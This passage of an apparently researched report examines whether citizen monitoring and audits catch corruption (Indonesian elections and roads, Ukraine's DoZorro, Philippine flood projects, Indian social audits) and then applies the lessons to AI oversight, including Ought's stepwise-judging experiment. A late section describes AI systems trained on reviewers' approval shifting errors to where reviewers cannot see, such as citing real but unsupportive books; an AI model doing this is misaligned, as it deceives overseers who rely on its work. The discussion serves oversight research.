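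KawalPemilu's founders kept the volunteers' names secret to protect them from bribes and threats, and stopped recruiting after about 460,000 forms because they feared that newcomers might be less trustworthy. On the fourth day, an attack by what the administrators called "hundreds of hackers" took the site down for a few hours. The secrecy made people suspicious of the volunteers. The founders answered that trust was unnecessary because a visitor could click on any figure and see the scanned form behind it.

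Subianto's side challenged the result in court, and the court upheld Widodo's victory. Graft and colleagues believe that testimony from KawalPemilu influenced the decision and that the project reduced mistrust between the two camps. Their evidence for the effect on trust is mainly interviews and social media comments, so the size of that effect is much less certain than the accuracy of the count.

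Another Indonesian project, Mata Massa, let people report campaign violations such as vote buying to the election supervisors by phone. It collected about 1,500 reports. A disputed election forces a court to decide, but Graft and colleagues note that the authorities reportedly did little about these reports.

### Ukraine's public tenders

DoZorro, a Ukrainian project, tries to follow each complaint until someone acts on it. Ukrainian public bodies publish their tenders (invitations to bid for a contract) on an electronic system called Prozorro. OECD's *DOZORRO* reports 4,500 tenders a day in 2019. The State Audit Service, with about 200 employees, had been reviewing fewer than 3,000 a year. Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption organisation, started DoZorro to involve businesses and the public.

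Losing bidders, suppliers and citizens can leave feedback on a tender through DoZorro, for example that its requirements fit only one company. The public body can reply and fix the problem. If it doesn't, an expert investigates and, if the complaint is valid, appeals to the authorities. People who complain also rate the reply from 1 to 5. DoZorro marks a tender as risky if nobody replies or the rating is below 3, and monitoring groups look at those tenders first. By March 2019, users had left more than 84,000 pieces of feedback.

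The monitoring groups use risk scores as well as complaints. DoZorro scores tenders on 40 risk indicators, and its team later trained an AI model to weigh them. The team trained the model on the choices of volunteers from the monitoring groups, who picked which of two tenders more deserved investigation. It then planned to update the model with each violation that monitors recorded. These updates should help the model find more of what monitors already find, but a type of fraud that they never notice would not enter the training data.

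In an early trial, six experienced organisations with similar resources monitored tenders for three months. Some reported 50 tenders and others 2,000, because some had studied contracts closely and written to the authorities, while others had counted every tender they opened. DoZorro therefore gave everyone a standard list of violations and made them record each phone call, letter and reply, as well as the checks in which they found nothing.

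In DoZorro's first three years, monitors recorded violations in 30,014 tenders worth about $4 billion, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *How do you build a network of citizen corruption fighters?*, an account by DoZorro's own organisers. The table assumes that no tender belongs to two groups.

| What happened | Tenders | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The violation was fixed | 4,215 | 14% | $0.5 billion |
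| An audit, investigation or other action began | 19,574 | 65% | $3 billion |
| Neither | 6,225 | 21% | $0.5 billion |

The organisers say they don't know whether the cases in the middle row will lead to anything.

A second count is much higher. Open Contracting Partnership's *Ukraine* reports that DoZorro had helped to fix 8,646 tenders by the middle of 2020, and that monitors had found violations in 33,348 by December of that year. The first number is 26% of the second. Compared with the first account, this one has 4,431 more fixed tenders but only 3,334 more with violations, so new discoveries can't explain the whole rise. Some of the pending cases may have been fixed later, or the two accounts may use "fixed" differently, since neither defines it. The OECD page reports that one-third of the cases reviewed by experts were resolved, but those cases had already been filtered. The most cautious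 reading is that between one in seven and one in four of the recorded violations led to a correction.

The website had 100,000 users a month, but members of 20 to 25 organisations found the 30,014 violations in tenders. These members trained together and discussed hard cases. The wider public supplied complaints, and people with experience decided which were valid.

The work has since become more specialised. Transparency International Ukraine reports that its DoZorro team checked over 1,300 tenders in 2024 and found violations in one in three. The team concentrated on construction and spent part of the year studying building codes and how to read cost estimates. They found possible overpayment in half of the construction purchases they analysed. They estimate that their work prevented about 2 billion hryvnias of wasteful spending, out of more than 25 billion in the tenders they checked.

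The team didn't choose tenders at random, so "one in three" is not the share of all Ukrainian tenders with violations. The older figures are even harder to turn into a rate. Transparency International Ukraine says its team and the wider community reviewed more than 40,000 purchases in eight years. If 33,348 of those had violations by the end of 2020, that leaves only about 7,000 for all the tenders without violations and all those checked since. Either the early monitors recorded little except violations, or the organisation has counted reviews in different ways.

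Many of the faults were honest mistakes, so the team contacts the buyer before anyone else. In November 2024 it noticed that the national energy regulator was paying over 40% more than the market price for office paper. The regulator cancelled the contract after the team's inquiry and bought the paper again, saving 585,000 hryvnias without involvement from auditors or police. The team went to the authorities only when a buyer refused to correct a large overpayment that the team had verified several times. Its appeals led to 34 criminal proceedings that year.

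Tender records can't show whether a purchase was needed. A town at war can buy paving stones at a fair price from an honest bidder and still be wasting money. The team tells citizens to raise such problems when the budget is being planned.

### Flood control in the Philippines

A tender can follow every rule even if the contractor never builds anything. In August 2025 the Philippine government published a list of flood-control projects on a website, Sumbong sa Pangulo ("complaint to the president"), so that the public could compare it with what had been built. The list covered 9,855 projects from July 2022 to May 2025, out of a flood budget of 545 billion pesos. According to *Filipinos urged* (Hilotin, 2025), the site gave each project's location, contractor, cost and completion date, and people could send anonymous reports with photographs. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said the effort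 needed "80 or 90 million pairs of eyes".

By mid-September the website had received 16,275 reports. Flores (2025), in *'Sumbong sa Pangulo' receives 16,000 infra complaints*, reports that the president's office planned to forward them all to a new investigating body, the Independent Commission for Infrastructure. There seems to be no published count of how many proved correct. The total can't be used instead, since several people may have reported the same broken wall, and Marcos warned that some complaints could be politically motivated or come from contractors who had lost projects.

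Officials meanwhile carried out their own inspections. In the news story *Dizon* (2025), Public Works Secretary Vince Dizon says that inspectors had checked 8,000 projects by 6 October and found that 421 of them, about 5%, did not exist. The inspectors came from his department, the economic planning department, the army and the police, and the story does not mention citizens' reports. Two months later, the army said that 252 of the 10,000 projects its personnel had inspected were missing, according to SunStar's *AFP inspected 252 'ghost' projects* (2025). The inspections may overlap, so adding the two figures could count some projects twice.

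The 421 missing projects are evidence of what the inspectors caught, because an inspector who visits every site on a list will find the missing ones without any tips. Some public reports probably did help, since Marcos personally inspected some of the projects that people complained about. Officials could measure the public's catch rate for this kind of fraud by matching the 16,275 reports with the 421 missing projects and calculating the share of those projects that at least one citizen had reported.

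The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ, 2026) writes that the website and a second public database "provided grist for investigations by legislators, journalists, and citizens". A citizens' group in Cebu used public information to identify at least six projects on one river and planned to visit them to see whether they existed.

The government found other warning signs by looking at the whole list. Of 2,409 accredited contractors, 15 had won 18% of the money, and many projects in different places had exactly the same cost. Such patterns can also point to bid rigging, but a neighbour who knows one river can't see them. For more than 6,000 projects, the list didn't specify what kind of structure the contractor was supposed to build, so a resident who saw a short wall might not be able to tell whether it was the whole project.

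### What a neighbour can see

A missing flood wall is about the easiest fraud for an untrained person to confirm. A resident can see that a wall listed on the website isn't there, without knowing anything about engineering or comparing several projects.

A wall in the wrong place is harder to spot. Near the town of Liloan, also in Cebu, officials found that contractors on a 149-million-peso project had departed from the master plan by building a riverbank wall before there was anywhere upstream to hold the water. PCIJ also cites an environment department finding that only 23% of over 5,300 flood-control projects had effectively protected communities. Some had made flooding worse or sent the water somewhere else. People in Liloan could see the wall, but they learned that it didn't protect them when a typhoon flooded the town in November 2025.

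Kickbacks may leave no trace at the project site. According to PCIJ's account of the scandal a year after it broke, politicians inserted projects into the national budget in return for a share of the money. Government engineers collected cash from contractors, packed it in suitcases and delivered it to politicians' aides in hotel car parks and at private homes. The bribes sometimes came to 60% of a project's cost. Since the official cost included the bribe, the amount on the website could still match the contract.

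Insiders exposed this part of the scheme. Former public works officials and contractors described the payments at congressional hearings, and former bodyguards testified that they had delivered luggage full of cash. Zaldy Co, a former congressman who chaired the House budget committee, made further accusations in Facebook videos after leaving the country. By July 2026, three former officials and one contractor had entered the witness protection programme. These insiders had taken part in the scheme or worked for people who did, so some had reasons to shift the blame, and the courts still have to test their claims. But inspecting flood walls could not have shown the public who delivered the cash.

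The public list may still have helped indirectly, since a missing project gives investigators a reason to question the engineer who certified it. But if officials expect residents to look for missing walls, they may build the walls and steal in less visible ways. Experiments on village monitoring have tested this possibility.

### Prosecutions and recovered money

The first 12 people jailed were two contractors and ten mid-level officials, according to a January 2026 count by PCIJ, which cited the news website Rappler. No elected or high-level officials were among them, though witnesses had accused several such officials of taking kickbacks. By July, at least 45 people faced charges, 33 of them former public works officials.

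On 7 September, prosecutors charged Martin Romualdez, a former Speaker of the House and a cousin of the president, with plunder (Mendoza 2026, *Martin Romualdez charged with plunder*). The anti-corruption court issued warrants for Romualdez, Co and two others over 7.44 billion pesos in alleged kickbacks (Ayeng 2026, *Romualdez arrested in San Juan hospital*). By 15 September, the court had sent Romualdez to jail (Villamente 2026, *Romualdez now at QC Jail*). The investigators' complaint against him had relied on Co's public accusations and the bodyguards' testimony. By early November, prosecutors had filed 79 flood-control cases with the same court (Daily Tribune, *Sandiganbayan Third Division*).

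Officials are also still pursuing cases over missing structures. On 30 October, more than a year after the list went online, the Ombudsman, who prosecutes corruption, suspended five engineers in Bulacan province over nonexistent projects worth 188 million pesos, according to *Ombudsman suspends 5 DPWH Bulacan officials over P188-M ghost projects* (Orcullo, 2026).

The Justice Department has separately handled 29 cases. Murcia (2026), in *DOJ Recovers P866.38 Million in Misused Flood Control Funds, Strengthens Accountability*, reports that ten had reached the courts, nine had gone to the Ombudsman or ended, and two were still pending. The department dismissed the other eight, all tax complaints, after a legal evaluation. A dismissal doesn't prove that the original suspicion was wrong, since prosecutors need stronger evidence to pursue a case than a person needs to send in a photograph.

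By October 2026 the government had recovered 866 million pesos. Senator Panfilo Lacson, who led the Senate's investigation, estimated that missing flood-control projects alone had cost the country about 180 billion pesos since 2016. If that estimate is roughly right, the government has recovered less than half of one percent of the money.

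## Do local monitors catch theft, or does the theft move?

To find out whether local monitoring stops theft or only moves it, researchers need a measure of theft that doesn't depend on what residents notice. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) got one by digging holes in village roads.

### An experiment on 608 village roads

The villages were in East and Central Java, Indonesia. Each was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using a government grant. The grant was typically about $8,800, more than an average village's annual budget. An elected committee bought the materials and hired the workers. Its members could steal by claiming money for materials that never arrived or wages for work that villagers had done for free.

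The committee had to account for its spending at three village meetings. These were open to everyone, but only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults usually came, most of them from the village elite. Olken randomly assigned villages to extra checks:

- **Audits.** Government auditors normally checked about 4% of projects. In some villages, the committee learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings to a public meeting.
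- **Invitations.** Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without a written invitation, so a village head who sends the invitations can choose the audience. Olken's team sent out 300 or 500 before each meeting, through either schools or neighbourhood heads.
- **Comment forms.** Some villages received an anonymous form with each invitation. Villagers returned the forms in sealed boxes, and a researcher read a summary aloud at the meeting.

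The table shows the number of villages in each group.

| | No extra invitations | Invitations | Invitations and comment forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual 4% chance of an audit | 114 | 105 | 106 |
| Certain audit | 93 | 94 | 96 |

After construction, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points on each road. They measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel and used the road's length and width to estimate the total quantities. Surveyors collected three to five prices for each material from suppliers and recent buyers, and took the median. Workers reported which tasks the project had paid for and how much it had paid. Olken compared the estimated cost with the committee's accounts and called the difference missing spending.

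Some sand blows off trucks even when nobody steals any. To allow for this, the team built four 60-metre test roads and compared the amount of material that went in with the amount the engineers could find afterwards. A mistake in this allowance would change the estimated level of theft in every village but have little effect on the comparison between groups. Nobody told the villagers about the engineers' survey until the engineers arrived.

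### What the audits changed

Missing spending averaged 27.7% in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2% in those that expected one. Estimates of the reduction range from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and whether they include extras such as culverts, and Olken settles on about eight. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough, since villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first visit. An audit cost $335 per village and reduced theft by an estimated $468.

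Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages where an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were failures of procedure, such as a missing receipt or a supplier's bid that was never written down. These might indicate theft but seldom proved it. Auditors can therefore find suspicious paperwork often even when the chance of punishment is low.

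The auditors checked the accounts and the construction site, but not who got jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These are large differences, since only about 30% of households in the survey had such work. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes this as a shift to a form of corruption that was harder for audits to detect.

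A committee that feared the auditors might have hired officials' relatives because it trusted them to work hard. If so, it should also have hired more people with many social ties in the village, but Olken found no significant sign of that. Officials' relatives also tended to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Both findings fit favouritism, but Olken calls them only suggestive.

Even if the theft moved, the village still gained. A job for a nephew is probably worth less to an official than cash, and the nephew may actually work on the road.

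### Why villagers reduced wage theft only

The invitations raised attendance by villagers outside the elite from 16 to 29 per meeting, and meetings became more likely to discuss possible corruption. But very few meetings took serious action, such as demanding money back or replacing a supplier. Total missing spending fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

That average combines two very different results, as the table shows for invitations without comment forms.

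| | Missing without invitations | Missing with invitations | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled labour | 36.9% | 18.0% | down 14 to 22 points |
| Materials | 20.9% | 22.1% | up about 1 point (could be chance) |

Materials made up about three quarters of total costs according to Olken's summary, or 68% of spending on the road itself. Unskilled labour made up about a fifth, so a 19-point fall in wage theft saved less than 4% of the road budget.

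If officials had made up for all the wages they could no longer steal by stealing more materials, missing materials would have risen by about 5 points. The estimated rise is about 1 point, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, so the experiment was too small to show whether the wage theft stopped or moved to materials.

Personal stake may explain the split. If villagers at a meeting discover that the committee billed for unpaid work, those who did the work can claim the wages, but if they discover that gravel is missing, everyone gets a slightly better road. Each villager can then hope somebody else will make the accusation, which economists call free riding. In support of this explanation, the invitations reduced wage theft less in villages where more of the workers came from outside and so could not attend the meetings. Olken treats this result as speculative, because committees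 may have hired outsiders for reasons connected with theft.

Perhaps villagers could also see wage theft more easily. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken 2009) compared their suspicions with the engineers' measurements. When missing spending was 10% higher, the probability that a villager suspected any corruption in the project rose by only 0.8%. Villagers were more suspicious when prices for materials were marked up, but they seemed unable to detect inflated quantities. The 2007 paper reports that suspicion was also unrelated to missing wages, which counts against the idea that wage theft was more visible. But the survey covered adults in general, and a man who had carried rocks for free would know more than his neighbours once he heard the committee claim to have paid for the work.

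The local elite could also control who took part. Comment forms that children brought home from school reduced missing spending by 5 to 9 points, though some of these estimates could be due to chance. Forms that neighbourhood heads handed out had no such effect. The forms returned through the heads rated the project slightly higher on average than those returned through schools (0.43 against 0.39 out of 1), even though more money was missing in the villages where heads gave them out. The heads had apparently chosen reviewers who would approve. For invitations without forms, the method of delivery made no clear difference.

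### When villagers leave the job to auditors

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed Olken's data and suggested that the average effect may also be weak because villagers make less effort when they know auditors are coming. They combined the villages that got only invitations with those that also got comment forms. The table shows average missing spending on the roads.

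| | No extra invitations | Through neighbourhood heads | Through schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual chance of an audit | 30.3% | 30.5% | 21.2% |
| Certain audit | 19.2% | 18.2% | 20.1% |

Participation reduced missing spending in the top right group, where schools delivered the invitations and no special audit was planned. After adjusting for differences between subdistricts, Gonzalez and colleagues estimate a reduction of 8.3 points, about the same as the effect of an audit. In villages that expected an audit, participation made no measurable difference. The published version, *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2025), reports that an audit reduced the effect of participation by more than 90%.

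Records of the meetings offer some support for this explanation. Invitations increased attendance whether or not a special audit was planned, but they led people to raise more problems and made serious action more likely only where no special audit was planned. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that villagers stayed quiet where an audit was planned because they thought their contribution would no longer affect the outcome.

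The reanalysis is weaker evidence than Olken's main result on audits. Its finding depends on one of four participation groups, and only 151 villages in the data received invitations through schools. The difference between audited and unaudited villages is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large up to a tenth of the time. The researchers also calculate that participation was almost three times as cost-effective as an audit, but they treat printing and delivering the invitations as free.

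They found no sign that participation led officials to hire more relatives in villages without a special audit. One possible reason is that villagers know who is related to whom and may have wanted the jobs themselves. But Olken had found that relatives of the project's head got more work in villages with comment forms, so the evidence is mixed.

### Social audits in Andhra Pradesh

The Javanese committees faced these checks during a single project, but auditors in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh returned to the same places, so officials there had time to learn from earlier audits.

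The audits covered MGNREGA, a national scheme that guarantees rural households up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. State and district auditors came to a subdistrict, recruited people who had worked on the scheme, and trained them for two days. Over about a week, the teams inspected the work sites and visited workers at home to check the payment records. They then read the complaints aloud at a public hearing, which the accused officials had to attend.

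For *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery* (2014), Afridi and Iversen collected the audit reports for 300 village councils, covering up to three rounds between 2006 and 2010. The complaint figures are averages per audit and include only complaints confirmed at the hearing.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 284 | 261 | 166 |
| Complaints about labour | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
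| Complaints about materials | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Average spending covered, in 2006 rupees | 0.89 million | 2.25 million | 2.31 million |

After adjusting for trends over time and differences between places, Afridi and Iversen estimate that complaints about materials were 197% higher in the second round than in the first, and 324% higher in the third, while complaints about labour did not change significantly. They conclude that officials had adapted to the audits by shifting theft to materials, where workers had less at stake and irregularities were harder to detect. The average irregularity in materials also involved more money, about 28,800 rupees compared with 10,300 for labour.

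The loss per labour irregularity seems to have fallen, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. The estimated drop between the second and third rounds is 54,000 to 65,000 rupees, several times the average loss, so a few very large cases may be responsible. The drop is also significant only at the 10% level. Over the same period, the state introduced a computer system for checking work records and paying wages, which may have reduced losses by itself.

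In a comment published with the paper, the economist Dilip Mookherjee argues that Afridi and Iversen overstate the support for their account. In the third round, the estimated increase in labour complaints was slightly larger than the increase in material complaints (1.4 per audit compared with 1.3), but less precise. The percentage increases look so different because material complaints started from a much lower level.

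Researchers also disagree about which irregularities were hard to detect. Afridi and Iversen include missing spending records, which account for the clearest increase. Mookherjee counts them as easy to detect, which seems reasonable, since an auditor who asks for a receipt will notice that there isn't one. Complaints about poor-quality materials, which both sides consider hard to detect, did not rise significantly. Complaints about bribes connected with materials rose between the second and third rounds, but again only at the 10% significance level.

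The raw totals could reflect a larger scheme with less wage theft just as well as a shift towards materials. Spending per audit rose about 2.6 times between the first and third rounds, and complaints about materials rose about 2.7 times. Per rupee spent, complaints about materials hardly changed and complaints about labour fell by more than half. Complaints about missing records still increased when Afridi and Iversen included spending in their analysis, so the scheme's growth may not explain everything.

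The lack of punishment is easier to establish. From 2006 to 2013, auditors in the eight districts held somebody responsible for 107,387 irregularities. Fewer than 1% ended in dismissal or criminal action, and officials had yet to recover 87% of the missing money. Most labour irregularities involved a local assistant who lived among the workers and might have felt ashamed at the hearing. The more senior officials, who were probably involved in the material irregularities, usually lived elsewhere.

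### Why complaints cannot measure theft

Mookherjee's more basic objection is that a successful audit does two things to the number of complaints. It increases the share of irregularities that people find, and it discourages officials from committing them:

complaints = irregularities × catch rate

Suppose a village has ten irregularities in the first round and the audit catches 30% of them, which produces three complaints. The next round produces six complaints. Irregularities may have doubled to 20 with the same catch rate, or there may still be ten with a catch rate of 60%. There could even be only eight with a catch rate of 75%, in which case theft fell while complaints doubled.

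Afridi and Iversen try to remove the effect of better detection by allowing for changes from year to year. This works if villagers learn about their rights at the same pace whether or not auditors visit again. But the audits taught people what to look for. In the first round, the audit teams filed 80% of the complaints about materials. By the third, villagers were filing complaints about materials too, and 60% of those concerned problems the researchers class as hard to detect. Some of the apparent increase in wrongdoing may therefore come from villagers getting better at finding it.

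Intimidation could have the opposite effect, since the next round would look cleaner if officials threatened those who complained. Afridi and Iversen repeated their analysis using only complaints from the audit teams, who were less exposed to threats, and again found more missing records. But audit teams also gain experience, so this check doesn't separate better detection from more wrongdoing either.

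Olken avoided the problem by having engineers dig holes in the roads and measure the gravel. Those measurements would not have changed if villagers had only become better at noticing missing gravel. The evidence that audits reduced theft in Indonesia is therefore much stronger than the evidence from complaints that theft moved in India. Andhra Pradesh also had no comparison group without audits, and the state did not randomize the timing of its visits.

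### How a check can push errors out of sight

The way officials stole materials in Java is the clearest sign that they adapt. Prices in the committees' accounts almost exactly matched market prices, so nearly all of the theft was in the quantities. A villager can ask a shop what sand costs but can't easily tell how much of it is under a road. Olken concludes that officials may deliberately hide theft where villagers are least able to detect it. If so, officials had already shifted their theft into quantities before the experiment began, in response to what villagers could ordinarily see.

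A shift like this can make a review look more successful as it becomes less effective. Suppose officials commit 100 thefts, half in wages and half in materials, and villagers catch 60% of the wage thefts and 10% of the materials thefts. They catch 30 + 5 = 35 in all. If the officials then move half of the wage thefts to materials, there are 25 wage thefts and 75 materials thefts, and the villagers catch 15 + 7.5, or about 22. Complaints fall by more than a third, though the officials steal as often as before and the villagers are just as observant.

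Officials will switch to another kind of theft only if they know what the reviewers check and have another method that is worth the trouble. Learning what is checked is easy when auditors announce their visit and read out the findings. If the other methods pay less or carry more risk, some of the theft will stop. This may have happened under the audits in Java, where missing spending fell even though more of the officials' relatives got jobs.

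### Systems trained on reviewers' verdicts

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute expect training on human approval to concentrate an AI system's errors where reviewers are weakest. This could happen without the system planning to deceive anyone. The village evidence makes this more plausible, but officials who want money are only a rough comparison for such a system.

Training could shift errors out of sight more strongly than the Indian audits shifted theft. Officials in Andhra Pradesh faced at most three rounds of audits in about four years and were rarely punished for what auditors found. A system in training can receive thousands of verdicts, each of which may change its behaviour. Afridi and Iversen give weak punishment as the main reason the audits failed to deter theft, and this is therefore much less of a problem in training.

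The comparison is weakest on motive. An official who can no longer steal wages still wants the money and has a reason to look for another source. A system that copies a date wrongly gains nothing from the mistake, so correcting it needn't cause another elsewhere. Errors are more likely to move when they help the system win approval. For example, if reviewers like answers with many references and reject invented ones, a system may learn to cite real books that don't support its claims. Each reference would pass a check in a library catalogue, and only someone who read the book would find the error.

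Developers also have more control than an Indonesian auditor over what the party being checked learns. They can keep some checks out of training, much as Olken kept the engineers' survey secret until the roads were finished. Those checks would become less reliable if developers repeatedly chose the version of the system that did best on them, because that selection also favours errors the checks miss.

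They can also compare the system's work on the same tasks before and after it trains on reviewers' verdicts, which nobody could do with a village road. Experts would need to check a random sample of the pieces that reviewers approved each time. If reviewers flag fewer errors after training but experts find more in the approved work, the errors have probably moved to places reviewers don't see.

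## What happens when an argument is judged one step at a time?

Factored oversight needs people who can judge one step of an argument without seeing the rest. A volunteer can identify a zebra without knowing what is in any other photograph, but a step in an argument is useful only if the steps around it are correct. Ought's 2020 experiment is the most direct test of whether people can judge a step on its own.

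### Claims about film reviews

Ought used people in every role and no AI system. The experts had read a whole film review, while the judges never saw it. The experiment worked as follows:

1. An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure either that the claim was true or that it was false.
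2. The same expert built a case for the claim, even if it was false. Subclaims supported the main claim, and quotations from the review supported each subclaim.
3. A second expert attacked each step with rebuttal quotations, but could not add any explanation.
4. Each judge saw one step and gave the probability that it held, from 0% to 100%. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and had to assume that the subclaims were true.

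Each judge saw at most 400 to 600 characters of evidence, while a whole review might have 5,000. Under Ought's weakest-link rule, the whole claim failed if the judges' combined verdict went against any step.

The main results cover 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. At least four people judged each step. Of the 2,722 judgments, 1,552 were of the full arguments, which had about four steps each, and the rest were of simpler versions of the same arguments.

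### An argument with five steps

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. In Ought's simplified version, four subclaims supported it:

- The reviewer stresses what the film says politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer stresses the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes how politically charged the film's reception was.
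- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

This argument has five steps. In four of them, judges check whether the quotations support a subclaim. In the fifth, judges take all four subclaims as true and decide whether the main claim follows.

The conclusion seems to follow, but none of the subclaims gives the reason for the reviewer's excitement, which was the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges overlooked this gap, although they could have noticed it in the fifth step without reading the review. The second expert had read the review but couldn't point out the gap, because no quotation from the review would have shown it.

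### How many false claims the judges rejected

At the best setting for the full arguments, the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, a catch rate of 96%. They also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, a false alarm rate of 58%. The catch rate is calculated from the raw counts because Ought's "recall" is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

Ought combined the judgments on a step by ranking them from lowest to highest and comparing the one at a chosen percentile with a threshold. The best setting used the 1st percentile, which is roughly the lowest judgment, and a threshold of 23%, so one very sceptical judge was usually enough to defeat a claim.

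Many true claims failed under this rule because each argument received about 32 judgments. Only 42% of the true claims survived, the same share that would survive if each judge independently vetoed a sound step 2.7% of the time (0.973³² = 0.42).

The next table compares the full arguments with the simpler versions. Ought chose the setting for each row separately, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. The first two rows include two extra arguments.

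| What the judges could see | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 26 of 26 (100%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| The claim and a few quotations | 24 of 26 (92%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| One step of the full argument | 24 of 25 (96%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |

When judges who saw only the claim had to choose between true and false, they were right about 20 of the 51 claims, which is no better than guessing. They caught every false claim only because the rule rejected almost everything.

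Evidence clearly helped, but the table doesn't show that splitting an argument into more steps did. In the second row, each judge saw a complete but very short argument. The result in the third row is slightly better, but Ought says the results don't establish a difference between the two rows. Some judges of the full arguments also had more text to read, which may have given them an advantage.

### How the result changes with the rule

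Ought picked the best settings after seeing the data, and other settings give very different results. The table shows the results of applying five of them to the full arguments.

| A step passes if | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| nearly the lowest judgment is above 23% | 24 of 25 (96%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| nearly the lowest judgment is above 29% | 24 of 25 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
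| the 25th percentile is above 50% | 16 or 17 of 25 (64% or 68%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| the median is above 75% | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| the 25th percentile is above 25% | 9 of 25 (36%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

The third row gives two numbers because Ought's figures are inconsistent. Ought reports in the text that the judges accepted nine false claims at this setting, but its accuracy table implies eight. The judges accepted 12 true claims. If those were 60% of all accepted claims, as in the table, the judges accepted 20 claims in total, and eight were false. With nine false claims, true claims would have made up 57%.

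The judges at this setting rejected false claims only slightly more often than true ones, and with so few claims the difference could easily be due to chance. The setting based on the median is worse than the first two on both counts. The first row alone makes stepwise judging look much more reliable than the data justify.

Ought didn't list the last setting as a rule, but the figures follow from its description of each argument's weakest step. Ought mainly wanted to avoid accepting false claims, and this setting accepts 16 of them. It would still be the better choice when few claims are false and an organiser has to follow up every rejection. If 20 of 1,000 claims were false, the first rule would catch about 19 of them but also reject about 570 true claims, so only 3% of its rejections would be correct. The last setting would catch seven and reject about 41 true claims, so 15% of its rejections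 would be correct.

The settings matter so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps the average judgment was above 50% even when the expert had written a false claim. Ought would have accepted more false claims if it had used the average, so the few sceptics provided useful information. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current methods of factored oversight assume one person can give a clear and correct judgment on each subtask. Ought's judges could not reliably do this even when they had only a few hundred characters about a film to read.

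### Why judges accepted false claims

To find out what had gone wrong, Ought examined the nine false claims it counted as accepted at the middle setting. More than one thing could have gone wrong in the same argument.

| Cause | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 |
| A step was too complex | 8 |
| The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| The claim was not clearly false | 3 |
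| The second expert chose poor rebuttals | 2 |

Seven of the nine arguments had both missing evidence and complex steps. Ought had split the arguments to make each step easy, but the judges still had to weigh fine points of wording and compare evidence with rebuttals. The two problems combined in the claim about the banned film, where a judge had to keep four related statements in mind and notice what was missing from all of them. AI reviewers also have trouble with missing material. Litvak's test included deletions that every system missed.

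The three claims that were not clearly false reflect a problem with the ground truth. Without them, the judges rejected 16 of 22 false claims at this setting, or 73%. Ought's staff identified the causes themselves after the experiment, so their counts are best treated as informed opinion.

Another false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film was about "slumming brats", but meant immature people in their twenties. Other remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college, but they were too scattered to fit into a short rebuttal.

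A careful judge who saw only those quotations could reasonably have believed the claim. According to Ought, evidence of this kind could make a false claim seem more than 60% likely, while someone who had read the whole review would put its probability below 10%. More judges would not have helped, since they would all have seen the same misleading quotations. Better training might have helped in the banned-film example, because the gap was visible in what the judges saw.

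In some cases the expert could quote only 200 characters when 300 would have been enough. Ought also suggested letting the second expert write a rebuttal claim and support it with quotations. The expert could then have said that the activists were adults, or that the reviewer had praised the film's art and not its politics.

### Why judges rejected true claims

At the middle setting, the judges rejected 12 true claims. In eight of these cases, mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed substantially. For example, some experts made a subclaim more specific than the evidence allowed.

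In six cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One reviewer described how a decent woman named Ruth puts up with an old racist at work, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her novel. The paragraph as a whole suggests the film is good, but the reviewer never says so in any one sentence, so an expert who has to support "the reviewer likes the film" with short quotations has little to choose from.

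Judges had done their task correctly in some of these false alarms. Ought asked them whether each step held, but counted a rejection as wrong if the main claim was true, even if the argument for it was bad. Such a rejection is a false alarm to someone who wants to know whether an AI system's conclusion is right, but not to someone who wants to know whether its reasoning is sound.

The experiment has other weaknesses, most of which Ought lists itself. The experts who wrote the claims were employees who knew the aim of the research, and they were told to choose claims that suited a two-level argument. Ought changed the judges' instructions slightly during the experiment. Many judges saw more than one step of the same argument, though Ought excluded the judgments of anyone who reported that this had given them extra context.

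### What splitting costs

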